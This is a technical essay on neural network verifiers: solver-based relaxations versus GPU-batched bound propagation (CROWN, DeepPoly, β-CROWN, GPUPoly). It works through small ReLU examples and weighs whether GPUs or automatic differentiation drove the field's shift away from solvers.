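# GPUs, automatic differentiation and the design of neural network verifiers

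## What a neural network verifier computes, and the two ways of doing it

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's output meets a stated property for every input in a given region. In the standard example, from image classification, the region contains every image made by changing each pixel of a correctly labeled photograph by at most some small amount ε. The verifier has to prove that the network gives all these images the same label as the photograph, or find one that it labels differently. Testing can't prove this, because the region contains far more images than anyone could try, and an attack program that finds no mislabeled image may have missed one.

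Some properties are more specific to the network's task. In *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) describe ACAS Xu, a small network that advises an aircraft on how to avoid another. If the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network should never rate a strong left or strong right turn as the worst option.

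Verifiers put such properties in the same form, f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in C, where C is a box that gives each input number a lower and an upper limit. For the image property, f is the network's score for the correct label minus its score for some other label, and the verifier proves one such statement for each rival label. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) show in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that more complicated properties also fit this form, because a few extra layers at the end of the network can turn any combination of linear inequalities, joined by AND and OR, into a single output number whose sign gives the answer. In every case, the verifier has to find the smallest value of f on C and check its sign.

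A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it always answers yes or no. Many useful verifiers are sound but incomplete. They compute a lower bound on the minimum of f over C instead of the minimum itself. If the bound is zero or more, the property holds. If it is negative, the result is inconclusive, because the property may be false or the bound may be too loose to prove it.

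### Why the ReLU makes this hard

These networks alternate linear layers with ReLUs. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and adds constants. A ReLU at each neuron then replaces negative numbers with zero (ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)). Without the ReLUs, the whole network would be one linear function, which is easy to minimise over a box by setting each input to whichever end of its range lowers the result.

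Some ReLUs still act as linear functions over the whole box. If a neuron's input z is never negative there, the ReLU outputs z, and if z is never positive, it outputs zero. The difficulty comes from unstable neurons, whose input can be both negative and positive over the box. Each of them can be on or off, so k unstable neurons allow up to 2ᵏ patterns, each with its own linear function. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects to find a method that is fast on every instance.

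To tell which neurons are unstable, a verifier needs a lower limit l and an upper limit u on each hidden neuron's input, called intermediate bounds. Interval arithmetic finds these with the least computation, by carrying a range of possible values through the network one layer at a time.

A very small network shows what goes wrong, and it will serve for the other methods too. It has one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons that both receive x. The output subtracts the second neuron from the first:

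f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

The true value of f(x) is always 0, so f(x) ≥ 0 holds with equality. Interval arithmetic places each ReLU's output in [0, 1] and their difference in [−1, 1], which gives a lower bound of −1. This bound is sound but too loose to prove f(x) ≥ 0, because interval arithmetic doesn't track that both neurons receive the same x.

### Handing the problem to a solver

Solver-based verifiers express the network as a set of constraints and pass them to a general-purpose solver. Some use satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which combine logical case analysis with arithmetic to search for values that violate the property. If the solver shows that no such values exist, the property holds.

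Others use mixed-integer solvers, which minimise a linear function when some of the variables must be whole numbers. The encoding that Bunel and colleagues give needs one yes-or-no variable δ for each unstable neuron. With z for the neuron's input and y for its output, the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·δ, y ≤ z − l·(1 − δ), with δ equal to 0 or 1.

Setting δ = 0 forces y = 0, and setting δ = 1 forces y = z, so the constraints describe the ReLU exactly. Exact verification is slow. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) reports that Reluplex, an SMT-based verifier from 2017, can take several hours on a single example for a network with 300 neurons.

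The way to make this cheaper is a relaxation, a simpler set of constraints that contains every behaviour of the network and possibly more. Suppose δ may be any number between 0 and 1. Then a little algebra removes δ altogether and leaves three constraints on an unstable neuron:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of y against z, these constraints form a triangle. Two sides are the ReLU itself, and the third is the straight line joining its end points at z = l and z = u. Researchers call this the triangle relaxation. The whole problem is now linear, so a linear-programming solver can find the minimum of f subject to the box, the equations of the linear layers and one triangle for each unstable neuron. This minimum is a sound lower bound because the triangles include all the real network's behaviour, but it is loose because they also include values the network can't produce.

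In the small example, l = −1 and u = 1 for both neurons, so the sloping upper side of the triangle is (x + 1)/2. The solver minimizes f by setting the first neuron's output to the lowest value the triangle allows, max(0, x), and the second's to the highest, (x + 1)/2. The difference is smallest at x = 0, where it equals −0.5. This bound is tighter than the −1 from interval arithmetic because the linear program keeps track of the shared x, but it is still too loose to prove the property. At the solution, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.5 from the same input, which is impossible in the real network.

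### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound turns a method for computing loose lower bounds into a complete verifier. It has long been used in optimisation, and Bunel and colleagues showed that the early verifiers Reluplex and Planet are both instances of it. The program keeps a list of open subproblems, starting with only the original problem. It repeatedly takes a subproblem off the list, splits it in two, and computes a lower bound on f for each half. If the bound is above zero, that half cannot contain a counterexample, so the program discards it. Any half it cannot discard goes back on the list. The run ends when the list is empty, which proves the property, or when the program finds a concrete input with f below zero, which refutes it.

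A verifier can split either the input box or an unstable neuron. Splitting the box works well when the network has few inputs, such as the five in ACAS Xu. The computation needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, though, and even a 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072. Most verifiers for image networks therefore split on an unstable neuron. One half adds the constraint that the neuron's input is at least zero, the other that it is below zero, and the neuron is linear in each half. Once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, no triangle remains and the linear program gives an exact answer for each case. This guarantees completeness, but in the worst case it takes 2ᵏ cases for k unstable neurons. To be practical, a verifier must compute tight enough bounds and choose neurons well enough to discard most of the tree early.

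In the small example, splitting only the first neuron does not help if the second keeps its range of [−1, 1], because the linear program still returns −0.5 on both sides of the split. Splitting both neurons gives four cases. If both are on, f = x − x = 0, and if both are off, f = 0 − 0 = 0. If the first is on and the second is off, f = x, but the split constraints require x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, so x = 0 and f = 0. The fourth case is symmetric. All four bounds are 0, so the property holds.

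### Pushing linear bounds backwards

The second family, bound propagation, does not use a solver. It carries linear lower and upper bounds through the network layer by layer, using only multiplication and addition. Its standard versions are CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, and DeepPoly, which came from a different group. LeCates and Wu (2026) treat the two as equivalent analyses in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*.

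CROWN relaxes an unstable neuron with two lines. The upper line is the triangle's upper side, u·(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line is α·z, where the slope α can be any number between 0 and 1. Every such line lies on or below the ReLU, so the final bound is sound for any α, and the choice of α affects only how tight it is. The triangle has two lower sides, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, and a solver has to work out which one is binding at each point. With a single lower line there is no such choice, so the bound can be computed by plain substitution instead of a solver.

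The substitution runs from the output towards the input. At the output, f is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. To get a lower bound on f, the program replaces each ReLU whose weight is positive by its lower line and each ReLU whose weight is negative by its upper line, since a negative weight times a larger value gives a smaller result. The bound is now a linear function of the last hidden layer's inputs. Those inputs are linear functions of the previous layer's outputs, so the program multiplies by the weight matrix between the two layers and repeats the replacement for the previous layer. At the input, the bound is a single linear function of x that lies below f everywhere in the box.

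On the small example the pass takes one step. The first ReLU has weight +1, so α·x replaces it. The second has weight −1, so its upper line 0.5x + 0.5 replaces it:

f(x) ≥ α·x − (0.5x + 0.5) = (α − 0.5)x − 0.5.

The last step is to minimise this line over the box, and a closed formula gives the minimum. In the example x runs from −1 to 1, so the minimum is −|α − 0.5| − 0.5. With α = 0 the line is −0.5x − 0.5, and the bound is −1, reached at x = 1. The original CROWN paper sets the slope α to 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise, which keeps the area between the line and the ReLU small. Here that rule gives α = 1, so the line is 0.5x − 0.5 and the bound is again −1, reached at x = −1.

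So with either of these slopes, bound propagation does no better than interval arithmetic on this network, and worse than the linear program. For example, the linear program's lower bound of −0.5 proves the slightly easier property f(x) ≥ −0.75, but propagation with α = 0 or α = 1 cannot prove it. However, α can be chosen freely, and at α = 0.5 the x terms cancel and the bound is −0.5, the same as the linear program's. Much of what follows is about how a program finds good slopes for thousands of neurons.

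Plain propagation also drops the constraints that splitting adds. In the case above where the first neuron is on and the second is off, f = x. The linear program includes both split constraints and gives 0. Plain propagation makes the two neurons linear but minimises x over the whole box, so it returns −1, with no neuron left to split. In a network this small, a verifier could shrink the range of x directly. But a split on a neuron deep inside a real network usually rules out a slanted piece of the input region, which the limits of a box can't express. Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with propagation alone is therefore incomplete, and their verifier called a linear-programming solver when propagation got stuck. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) later brought the constraints into the propagated bound through an extra multiplier, β.

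In return, propagation takes relatively little computation and has a very regular structure. It computes the lower bound on a network of many layers as a chain of matrix products, alternating weights and slopes, with a running constant. The same procedure gives the intermediate bounds by treating each hidden neuron in turn as the output. For a network with m layers of n neurons each, Zhang and colleagues put the total at the order of m²n³ operations, which grows quickly but not exponentially, unlike the worst case of an exact solver.

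### GPUs, tensor libraries and automatic differentiation

Three technologies recur in the argument about why propagation took over. The first is the GPU, or graphics processing unit, a processor with thousands of simple arithmetic units that carry out the same instruction on many numbers at once. It multiplies large matrices far faster than an ordinary processor (a CPU), but does badly when each step depends on the result of the one before or when different units need to do different things. The backward pass of bound propagation suits a GPU well. Linear-programming solvers traditionally proceed by long sequences of dependent steps, and Wang and colleagues wrote that verifiers built on them "cannot be accelerated on GPUs". Elsewhere in the same paper they wrote only that such a verifier "is hard to parallelize on GPUs", and this difference matters to the argument.

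A tensor library, such as PyTorch, is software that runs operations on large arrays of numbers (tensors). The programmer specifies an operation, such as multiplying two arrays, and the library supplies fast code for whatever processor is present, so the same program runs on a CPU or a GPU. LeCates and Wu's propagator, Luna, uses the Torch library for its core array operations, which run on a GPU if one is available and on a CPU otherwise. Arrays also make batching easy, because a few hundred subproblems can be stacked into one larger array and processed in a single operation.

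Automatic differentiation computes the exact gradients of a program, which are the rates at which its result changes as each input changes. The library records every operation as the program runs, then goes back through the record and combines the derivatives of the steps using the chain rule. For example, if a program computes the bound −|α − 0.5| − 0.5, the gradient at α = 0 is 1, so a small increase in the slope α raises the bound by the same amount. Without automatic differentiation, someone has to derive and code the formula for every gradient by hand. Xu and colleagues make this point about GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly written directly in CUDA C++, the language for programming Nvidia's GPUs.

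### From solvers to propagation

In 2020 Xu and colleagues could still write that most complete verifiers relied on computationally demanding solvers. That changed quickly in the annual competition, VNN-COMP. Brix and colleagues record that every team used only CPUs in 2020, that one of the top four did so in 2021, and that all of the top three chose GPU machines in 2022. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) found the best tools converging on GPU-enabled linear bound propagation inside branch and bound. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list α,β-CROWN, a propagation-based verifier written on top of PyTorch, in first place, and ten of the thirteen tools ran on a GPU machine. However, one of the ten, NNV, uses the GPU for only one of its methods,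 and α,β-CROWN still calls a mixed-integer solver on smaller networks. The winning tools also changed their algorithm, processor and software at nearly the same time, so we can't tell from the rankings which change made them win. Propagation might have beaten the solvers on any machine, since CROWN was useful even without a GPU. Zhang and colleagues wrote the first version in NumPy, an array library for the CPU, and reported bounds for a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one core. Or propagation may have won what Sara Hooker calls a hardware lottery, in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, and solvers with as much engineering behind them on the same GPUs would have kept their place.

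## Batched computation on GPUs, and the case that it decided the matter

Bound propagation with ordinary slopes gives looser bounds than a linear program, so branch and bound has to split more often before it can discard a subproblem. In 2020 Xu and colleagues noted that researchers generally thought such bounds too loose for complete verification. But a verifier can still work with loose bounds if it can compute enough of them. The case for the GPU is that it made propagated bounds thousands of times faster to compute without speeding up a solver's bounds, and that this reversed the ranking of the two methods.

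### One bound is a chain of matrix products

Take a network with four inputs, hidden layers of six and five neurons, and one output f. Its weight matrices are W₁ (6 × 4), W₂ (5 × 6) and W₃ (1 × 5), with the number of rows given first. To evaluate the network at a point, a program multiplies by W₁, applies the ReLUs, multiplies by W₂, applies the ReLUs again and multiplies by W₃. CROWN's lower bound on f is a linear function of the input, and its coefficients are

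W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁,

where D₂ and D₁ hold the slopes of the lines that replace the ReLUs, one slope per neuron. The program works from left to right. It starts with the five numbers in W₃, multiplies each by its slope, and multiplies the resulting row by W₂ to get six numbers. It multiplies those by their slopes and then by W₁, which leaves four numbers, one for each input. A running constant collects the intercepts of the upper lines.

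Training a network involves almost the same computation. The gradient of f with respect to its input is also W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁, except that each slope is 1 if the neuron is on at that input and 0 if it is off. A bound on f therefore takes about as much work as one backward pass in training, and the chips and libraries built for training speed it up too.

Only the choice of line has no counterpart in training. It depends on the sign of each neuron's coefficient, which the program has just computed. On a GPU, a program can compute both versions for every entry and keep the one that matches the coefficient's sign, so all the units still carry out the same instructions.

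### Stacking neurons and stacking subproblems

Processing a single row of five numbers leaves nearly all of a GPU idle. Verifiers use more of the GPU by batching over neurons and subproblems.

Batching over neurons speeds up the intermediate bounds. Each of the five neurons in the second hidden layer needs a lower and an upper bound. Instead of running ten separate backward passes, the program can put all ten starting rows into one 10 × 6 matrix, with W₂ for the lower bounds and −W₂ for the upper ones. One multiplication by slopes and one by W₁ then give a 10 × 4 matrix with one row for each bound. The first hidden layer needs no relaxation, because its inputs are linear functions of x.

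Batching over subproblems speeds up branch and bound. After some splitting, the program has many open subproblems, which share the network's weights W₁, W₂ and W₃ and differ only in their splits, and so in their limits and slopes. If a neuron is on in one subproblem, both of its lines have slope 1 in that subproblem's row, and if it is off, both have slope 0. So 200 subproblems fit into the 200 rows of one matrix.

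| Stage of the pass | One bound on f | Limits for 5 neurons | f in 200 subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 × 5 | 10 × 6 | 200 × 5 |
| After multiplying by W₂ | 1 × 6 | (not needed) | 200 × 6 |
| After multiplying by W₁ | 1 × 4 | 10 × 4 | 200 × 4 |

The split multiplier β adds one step to this. After multiplying by the slopes, the program subtracts β from the entry of each neuron that a split has turned on and adds β to the entry of each neuron that a split has turned off. The result is still a lower bound because neither change can raise the line inside the subproblem. In the network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with the first neuron on and the second off, plain propagation returned −1. If the program subtracts βx with β = 1, it gets the exact answer, 0.

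Xu and colleagues ran branch and bound in batches. In each round the program takes n subproblems off the list, splits each in two and bounds the 2n halves in one pass. The leading solver-based verifiers of the time split one subproblem per round. On a GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2017, Xu and colleagues set n to 400 for their smallest network and 200 for two larger ones. They estimated that batching could make the search up to n times faster.

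That factor is an upper limit, since the list may hold fewer than n subproblems early in a run. But branch and bound suits batching unusually well, because if the property is true, the verifier must eventually deal with every open subproblem, so work done out of order isn't wasted. Batching also works when the verifier splits the input box. Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli (2023), in *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing*, measure how much of the box violates a property. Their program can't stop at the first counterexample, so it has many nodes to check, and it checks each level of the tree at once on a GPU.

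Batching over neurons is the more demanding of the two. Müller, Serre and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, point out that backpropagation starts from a single number, the loss, while DeepPoly starts a new backward pass at every layer, with one row for each neuron in that layer. Computing the final bound on f resembles training, but the intermediate bounds need more computation and memory than that comparison suggests, because a convolutional layer can have orders of magnitude more neurons than the output layer.

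### Why the simplex method gains little from a GPU

A linear-programming solver handles the same subproblem very differently. The constraints enclose a solid with flat faces, in a space with one dimension for each variable, and a linear function always has its minimum at one of the corners. The simplex method, a standard algorithm in commercial solvers, starts at a corner and moves along an edge to a neighbouring corner that is no worse, repeating this until no edge leads lower. Each move is called a pivot.

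For f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), the variables are x and the two ReLU outputs y₁ and y₂, and the solver minimises y₁ − y₂. Suppose it starts at the corner x = y₁ = y₂ = 1, where the difference is 0. Lowering x while keeping y₁ = x and y₂ = (x + 1)/2 reduces the difference until it reaches −0.5 at x = 0, where the constraint y₁ ≥ 0 stops y₁ from falling further. Lowering x any more would increase the difference, so the solver stops after one pivot.

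A network with several thousand neurons gives a linear program with thousands of variables and constraints, and solving it can take thousands of pivots. At each pivot the solver chooses which constraint to release, works out how far it can move before another constraint blocks it, and records the new corner. This requires solving systems of equations in a square matrix, called the basis, that describes the current corner. The basis has thousands of rows but is mostly zeros, so solvers factorise it into two triangular matrices, store only the nonzero entries, and update these factors after each pivot instead of recomputing them.

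The simplex method is a poor fit for a GPU. Its pivots can't run in parallel, because each one starts from the corner where the previous one ended. Within a pivot, many of the unknowns in a triangular system must be solved one after another, since each depends on earlier ones. The nonzero entries are scattered in memory, and there are often too few of them to keep thousands of processing units busy.

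Batching doesn't help much either. Four hundred subproblems start from nearly the same linear program, but after a few pivots each one is at a different corner, with its own basis, pattern of zeros and next pivot. Some finish after ten pivots and others after a thousand. Bound propagation multiplies all 400 rows by the same weight matrix, but the simplex method has no such shared matrix. On a CPU, solvers can save work by starting a subproblem from its parent's final corner, which often leaves only a few pivots to do, but this makes the work even less uniform. These objections apply to the simplex method in particular, since other algorithms for linear programs consist mostly of matrix-vector products, which GPUs handle well.

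The simplex method also doesn't prevent a verifier from giving each CPU core its own subproblem, but the verifiers of 2020 mostly didn't do this. Xu and colleagues report that two of the solver-based verifiers they compared against, BaBSR (the branch-and-bound verifier by Bunel and colleagues) and MIPplanet, could use only one CPU core effectively because they rely on the commercial solver Gurobi. They gave every method one core, plus a GPU for those that could use one, so some of the gap comes from how developers had built the solver-based verifiers. Xu and colleagues' own verifier still needs to solve an occasional linear program, and it can send these to several cores at once.

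### The 2021 results on three image networks

The most striking results for the GPU come from Wang and colleagues, who tested β-CROWN on a benchmark from the 2020 competition. The benchmark has three small convolutional networks, called Base, Wide and Deep, which have between 3,172 and 6,244 ReLUs and classify small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Each network comes with 100 properties, each specifying an image, an ε and one wrong label. Every method had one hour per property.

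The table gives averages over the 100 properties for some of the verifiers. BaBSR is the name of both a verifier and its rule for choosing which neuron to split. Wang and colleagues ran β-CROWN once with this rule and once with a newer one, filtered smart branching (FSB), which tests a few candidate splits with quick propagated bounds before picking one.

| Verifier | Source of the bounds | Base: time (s) | Base: branches | Base: timeouts | Deep: time (s) | Deep: branches |
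|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | Linear-programming solver | 2,368 | 1,021 | 36% | 2,751 | 401 |
| BDD+ with BaBSR rule | Layer-by-layer decomposition of the linear program, on a GPU | 808 | 195,480 | 20% | 266 | 12,723 |
| Fast-and-Complete | Propagation on a GPU, without β | 695 | 119,523 | 17% | 106 | 2,455 |
| β-CROWN with BaBSR rule | Propagation on a GPU, with β | 226 | 509,609 | 6% | 6.1 | 205 |
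| β-CROWN with FSB | Propagation on a GPU, with β | 118 | 208,018 | 3% | 5.7 | 41 |

On Base, BaBSR took 2,368 seconds on average and explored about 1,020 branches, while β-CROWN with FSB took 118 seconds and explored about 208,000. Dividing these averages gives about 2.3 seconds per branch for BaBSR and about 1,760 branches per second for β-CROWN, roughly 4,000 times the rate. With BaBSR's splitting rule, β-CROWN explored about 510,000 branches in 226 seconds, which would take BaBSR nearly two weeks at its average rate. On Wide, BaBSR averaged 2,871 seconds and β-CROWN with FSB averaged 78.

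I would be careful with these averages, because the one-hour limit distorts them.

If the table counts each timeout as 3,600 seconds, β-CROWN's three failures on Base account for about 108 seconds of its 118-second average, and the other 97 properties averaged around ten seconds. The same three runs probably produced most of the 208,000 branches. BaBSR takes 2.3 seconds per branch, so it can't explore more than about 1,550 branches in an hour, and its average of 1,020 understates how many the properties need.

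The results on Deep fit the GPU argument less well. β-CROWN with FSB took 5.7 seconds and 41 branches, while the solver took 2,751 seconds and 401 branches. Xu and colleagues had fitted 200 subproblems into one batch for this network, so 41 branches don't come close to filling a GPU. Batching over subproblems can therefore explain little of the 480-fold gap, and faster intermediate bounds or a tighter final bound must explain more of it. An extra branch does add little time when the batch has room, since β-CROWN with the BaBSR rule needed five times as many branches as with FSB and took only 0.4 seconds longer.

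The comparison also doesn't use the same machine for every verifier. Wang and colleagues copied the times of two verifiers, ERAN and OVAL, from the report on the 2020 competition, and for the other baselines they used the times each verifier's developers had reported. Xu and colleagues did run their comparison on one machine, and the gap was still large. On Deep, BaBSR averaged 2,855 seconds and their GPU verifier averaged 82.

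A GPU was not enough by itself, either. BDD+ and Fast-and-Complete both ran on GPUs, and on Base both took at least three times as long as β-CROWN with the same splitting rule. β-CROWN differed from Fast-and-Complete, Xu and colleagues' verifier, mainly in its split multiplier, which is a change to the algorithm. All these runs date from 2020 and 2021. They help explain why developers changed their approach then, but they don't show how today's verifiers compare.

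### DeepPoly on a CPU and on a GPU

GPUPoly comes closer to a test of the hardware, because it computes the same bounds as DeepPoly, an existing CPU program. Müller and colleagues rewrote DeepPoly by hand in CUDA and ran the new version on an Nvidia Tesla V100, a data-centre GPU with 16 GB of memory. They ran the original, which already used several cores in parallel, on a 14-core Intel Xeon. Both programs analysed 500 images on each of six networks and proved the same properties. The table gives the median times. The "robust" networks were trained with DiffAI, which makes networks easier to verify.

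| Network | Neurons | Training | DeepPoly on CPU | GPUPoly on GPU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6 × 500 | 3,010 | Normal | 8.3 s | 9.06 ms | 900 |
| MNIST ConvSuper | 88,000 | Normal | 271 s | 266 ms | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10 6 × 500 | 3,010 | Normal | 15 s | 8.04 ms | 1,900 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 48,000 | Robust | 12 s | 0.54 ms | 22,000 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 62,000 | Robust | 38 s | 0.73 ms | 52,000 |
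| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | 230,000 | Robust | 309 s | 4.54 ms | 68,000 |

The ratios here come from dividing the medians. The paper's text gives a gain of up to 250 times on normally trained networks, which doesn't match its table.

The hardware alone cannot explain ratios this large. Müller and colleagues say a GPU offers at least an order of magnitude more parallelism than a modern CPU, but even the smallest ratio in the table is about 900. Two other changes contributed.

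GPUPoly skips work that DeepPoly does. It first runs interval arithmetic through the network to get rough limits for every neuron. If these show that a neuron is stable, a tighter bound gains nothing, so GPUPoly drops that neuron's row from the matrix. It checks again during the backward pass and drops more rows as their bounds improve. Robust training leaves few unstable neurons, so GPUPoly can drop most of the rows, which is why the last three ratios are so much larger than the first three. The same shortcut would speed up a CPU program.

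Which rows to drop also depends on the data, but GPUPoly still drops them in parallel. Each GPU thread takes one row and writes 1 if the row must stay and 0 if it can be dropped. A running total of these numbers, which a GPU can also compute in parallel, gives each remaining row its place in a smaller matrix. So data-dependent steps can run on a GPU if they come in large, uniform groups, but the pivots of the simplex method don't come in such groups.

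GPUPoly also stores its coefficients differently. A neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a small window of the layer before it. In the paper's example, one neuron depends on a 3 × 3 × 2 block in the previous layer and a 4 × 4 × 2 block in the layer before that. GPUPoly stores the coefficients for these blocks as small dense matrices and multiplies them directly. DeepPoly's CPU version stores each nonzero coefficient with its index, which prevents even a CPU from applying one instruction to several numbers at once. Some of the 900-fold gain therefore comes from a better layout, which a rewritten CPU program might also use.

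GPUPoly took a median of 34.5 milliseconds per image on the largest network that Müller and colleagues tested, a 34-layer residual network with about 967,000 neurons. It verified 229 of the 356 images that the network classified correctly. They compared GPUPoly on this network only with another GPU method, so there is no CPU time for comparison. The time also depends heavily on how the network was trained. An 18-layer network with 558,000 neurons took 16.9 milliseconds after DiffAI training. The same architecture took 397 seconds after PGD training, which trains the network on adversarial images but doesn't aim to make proofs easy. Both runs used the same GPU, although the PGD-trained network had a smaller ε (1/500 instead of 8/255).

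Müller and colleagues also accounted for rounding error. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so each operation rounds its result, and a long sum can change slightly if its terms are added in a different order. A computed lower bound of 0.000001 might really be negative, which would make the proof invalid. GPUPoly therefore replaces each coefficient in its bounds with a small interval, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. It also widens its sums to cover any order in which the network itself may add its terms. This doubles the memory, more than doubles the arithmetic, and rules out standard matrix libraries, so the team wrote its own matrix multiplication. CR-IBP, the PyTorch-based verifier they compared with GPUPoly, has no such protection.

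### What the comparisons leave open

Both comparisons change more than the processor. GPUPoly kept DeepPoly's bounds but changed the data layout and skipped the stable neurons. β-CROWN differs from BaBSR in its processor, the number of subproblems it handles at once and how it computes each bound. The GPU could account for the whole 4,000-fold difference in branches per second only if a propagated bound took as long as a linear program when both run on a CPU, which is unlikely because propagation needs much less arithmetic. Only running the same propagation code without a GPU can separate the effect of the GPU from that of the bounding method.

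The quality of the bounds also changed. Propagation with fixed slopes is fast on a GPU but loose. β-CROWN instead adjusted its slopes and split multipliers by gradient ascent for each batch of subproblems, and it needed fewer branches than the solver on Deep. A faster processor can't reduce the number of branches a proof needs, so the reduction must have come from the bounds.

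## Automatic differentiation, and the case that gradients mattered more than the GPU

The verifiers that overtook the solvers in 2020 and 2021 computed bounds in bulk and also tuned them. They adjusted the slope of every unstable neuron, and later the multiplier of every split, to raise each bound before accepting it. This requires the gradient of the bound with respect to thousands of numbers, which a tensor library can compute automatically if the bound is written in its operations. According to a second explanation of the shift, automatic differentiation therefore deserves most of the credit, and the GPU only sped up a method that already worked.

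### Raising a bound by gradient steps

On the small network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1, propagation gave the lower bound −|α − 0.5| − 0.5. This bound is −1 at α = 0 and −0.5 at α = 0.5, which is the best this relaxation allows.

A verifier uses a general substitution procedure rather than this formula. The procedure multiplies the first neuron's weight, 1, by α and the second neuron's weight, −1, by 0.5, then adds the results to get the coefficient of x, a = α − 0.5. The last step computes the bound, −|a| − 0.5. PyTorch then works back through these operations. The bound falls by 1 for each unit that |a| rises. At α = 0, a is negative, so |a| falls by 1 for each unit that a rises. Finally, a rises by 1 for each unit that α rises. The gradient is the product of these three rates, −1 × −1 × 1 = 1.

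Gradient ascent moves α a small distance in the direction of the gradient and repeats. If each step is 0.1 times the gradient, α goes from 0 to 0.5 in five steps and the bound rises from −1 to −0.5. Steps of 0.2 times the gradient are too large, because α reaches 0.4 and then alternates between 0.6 and 0.4, which keeps the bound at −0.6. If a very large step takes α outside the range from 0 to 1, the program moves it back to the nearer end.

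Rounding error aside, none of this can make the verifier unsound, because every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower bound. A bad step only produces a looser bound, so the program can keep the best bound so far and stop after any step. The version of the simplex method described earlier approaches the minimum from above, so it gives no valid lower bound until it reaches the last corner. Solvers can avoid this by working on the dual problem, in which every candidate solution gives a valid lower bound. Tuning slopes is closely related to this approach.

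In practice the program takes few steps. Xu and colleagues used 100 for the first bound on the whole problem and 10 for each later batch of subproblems, stopping early if the bound passed zero or no longer improved.

Automatic differentiation makes each step practical. If a network has 1,000 unstable neurons, one backward pass through the recorded computation gives the derivatives for all 1,000 slopes, and takes a small multiple of the work of computing the bound once. Estimating them by changing each slope slightly in turn would mean computing 1,000 extra bounds per step. The program can also process a batch of subproblems in one pass by differentiating the sum of their bounds. Each subproblem has its own slopes, which affect only its own bound, so the pass gives the correct gradient for every subproblem.

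### Tuning the split multipliers

A bound of −0.5 doesn't prove f ≥ 0, so the verifier has to split neurons into on and off cases. Splitting both neurons gives four subproblems, with no slopes left to tune. Plain propagation gets the exact bound of 0 when both neurons are on or both are off, but returns −1 for each of the two contradictory subproblems, where one is on and the other is off.

Take the one with the first neuron on and the second off, where f = x. Subtracting β₁x for the first split and adding β₂x for the second gives, for any β₁ and β₂ of zero or more,

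f(x) ≥ (1 − β₁ + β₂)x,

and the lowest value of the right-hand side over the box is −|1 − β₁ + β₂|. With both multipliers at 0 this is −1 again. The gradient there is 1 for β₁ and −1 for β₂. With steps of 0.25, the program raises β₁ to 0.25 and would lower β₂ to −0.25, which it resets to 0 because a multiplier can't be negative. After four steps β₁ is 1, β₂ is still 0, and the bound is 0.

The other contradictory subproblem, with the first neuron off and the second on, has f = −x and the bound −|−1 + β₁ − β₂|, so setting β₁ = 1 also raises it to 0. All four bounds are now 0, which proves f ≥ 0 without a linear program. Xu and colleagues had used this network as the counterexample in their proof of incompleteness.

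At β₁ = β₂ = 0, f = x is lowest on the box at x = −1. The first neuron's input there is −1, which violates its split (x ≥ 0) by 1, so the gradient for β₁ is 1. The second neuron's input satisfies its split (x ≤ 0) by a margin of 1, so the gradient for β₂ is −1. Gradient ascent therefore raises the multiplier of a split that the current lowest point violates and lowers the multiplier of one that it satisfies.

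The same mechanism finds subproblems that contain no inputs at all. Suppose the two neurons receive x − 0.2 and x + 0.2 instead of x. With the first on and the second off, x must be at least 0.2 and at most −0.2, which is impossible. There f = x − 0.2, and the bound with multipliers is

(1 − β₁ + β₂)x − 0.2 + 0.2β₁ + 0.2β₂.

Setting β₁ = 1 + β₂ removes the x term and leaves 0.4β₂, which grows without limit as β₂ grows. Wang and colleagues use this to detect impossible subproblems, because a bound that keeps rising shows that the splits contradict each other.

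### Tuning the limits on hidden neurons

In a deeper network, the limits l and u on each hidden neuron also come from propagation, and they have their own tunable slopes.

To see the effect, add a layer to the small network. Let h = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) and f = −ReLU(h), which is again always 0. If the program computes the limits on h with slopes of 0 or 1, it gets h between −1 and 1. With slopes of 0.5 it gets h between −0.5 and 0.5. The line above ReLU(h) is (h + 1)/2 for the wide limits and (h + 0.5)/2 for the narrow ones. A final backward pass then gives these bounds on f:

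| Slopes tuned | Limits on h | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|---|
| None (slopes at 0 or 1) | −1 to 1 | −1 |
| Only those in the final pass | −1 to 1 | −0.75 |
| Those in the final pass and those behind the limits | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 |

A linear program built on the wide limits also returns −0.75, and it can't do better because its triangles are fixed before the solver starts. Making l and u variables would put products and ratios of variables into the constraints, so the program would no longer be linear. With the limits fixed, tuned propagation can at best match the linear program, but it can beat the linear program when it also tunes the limits.

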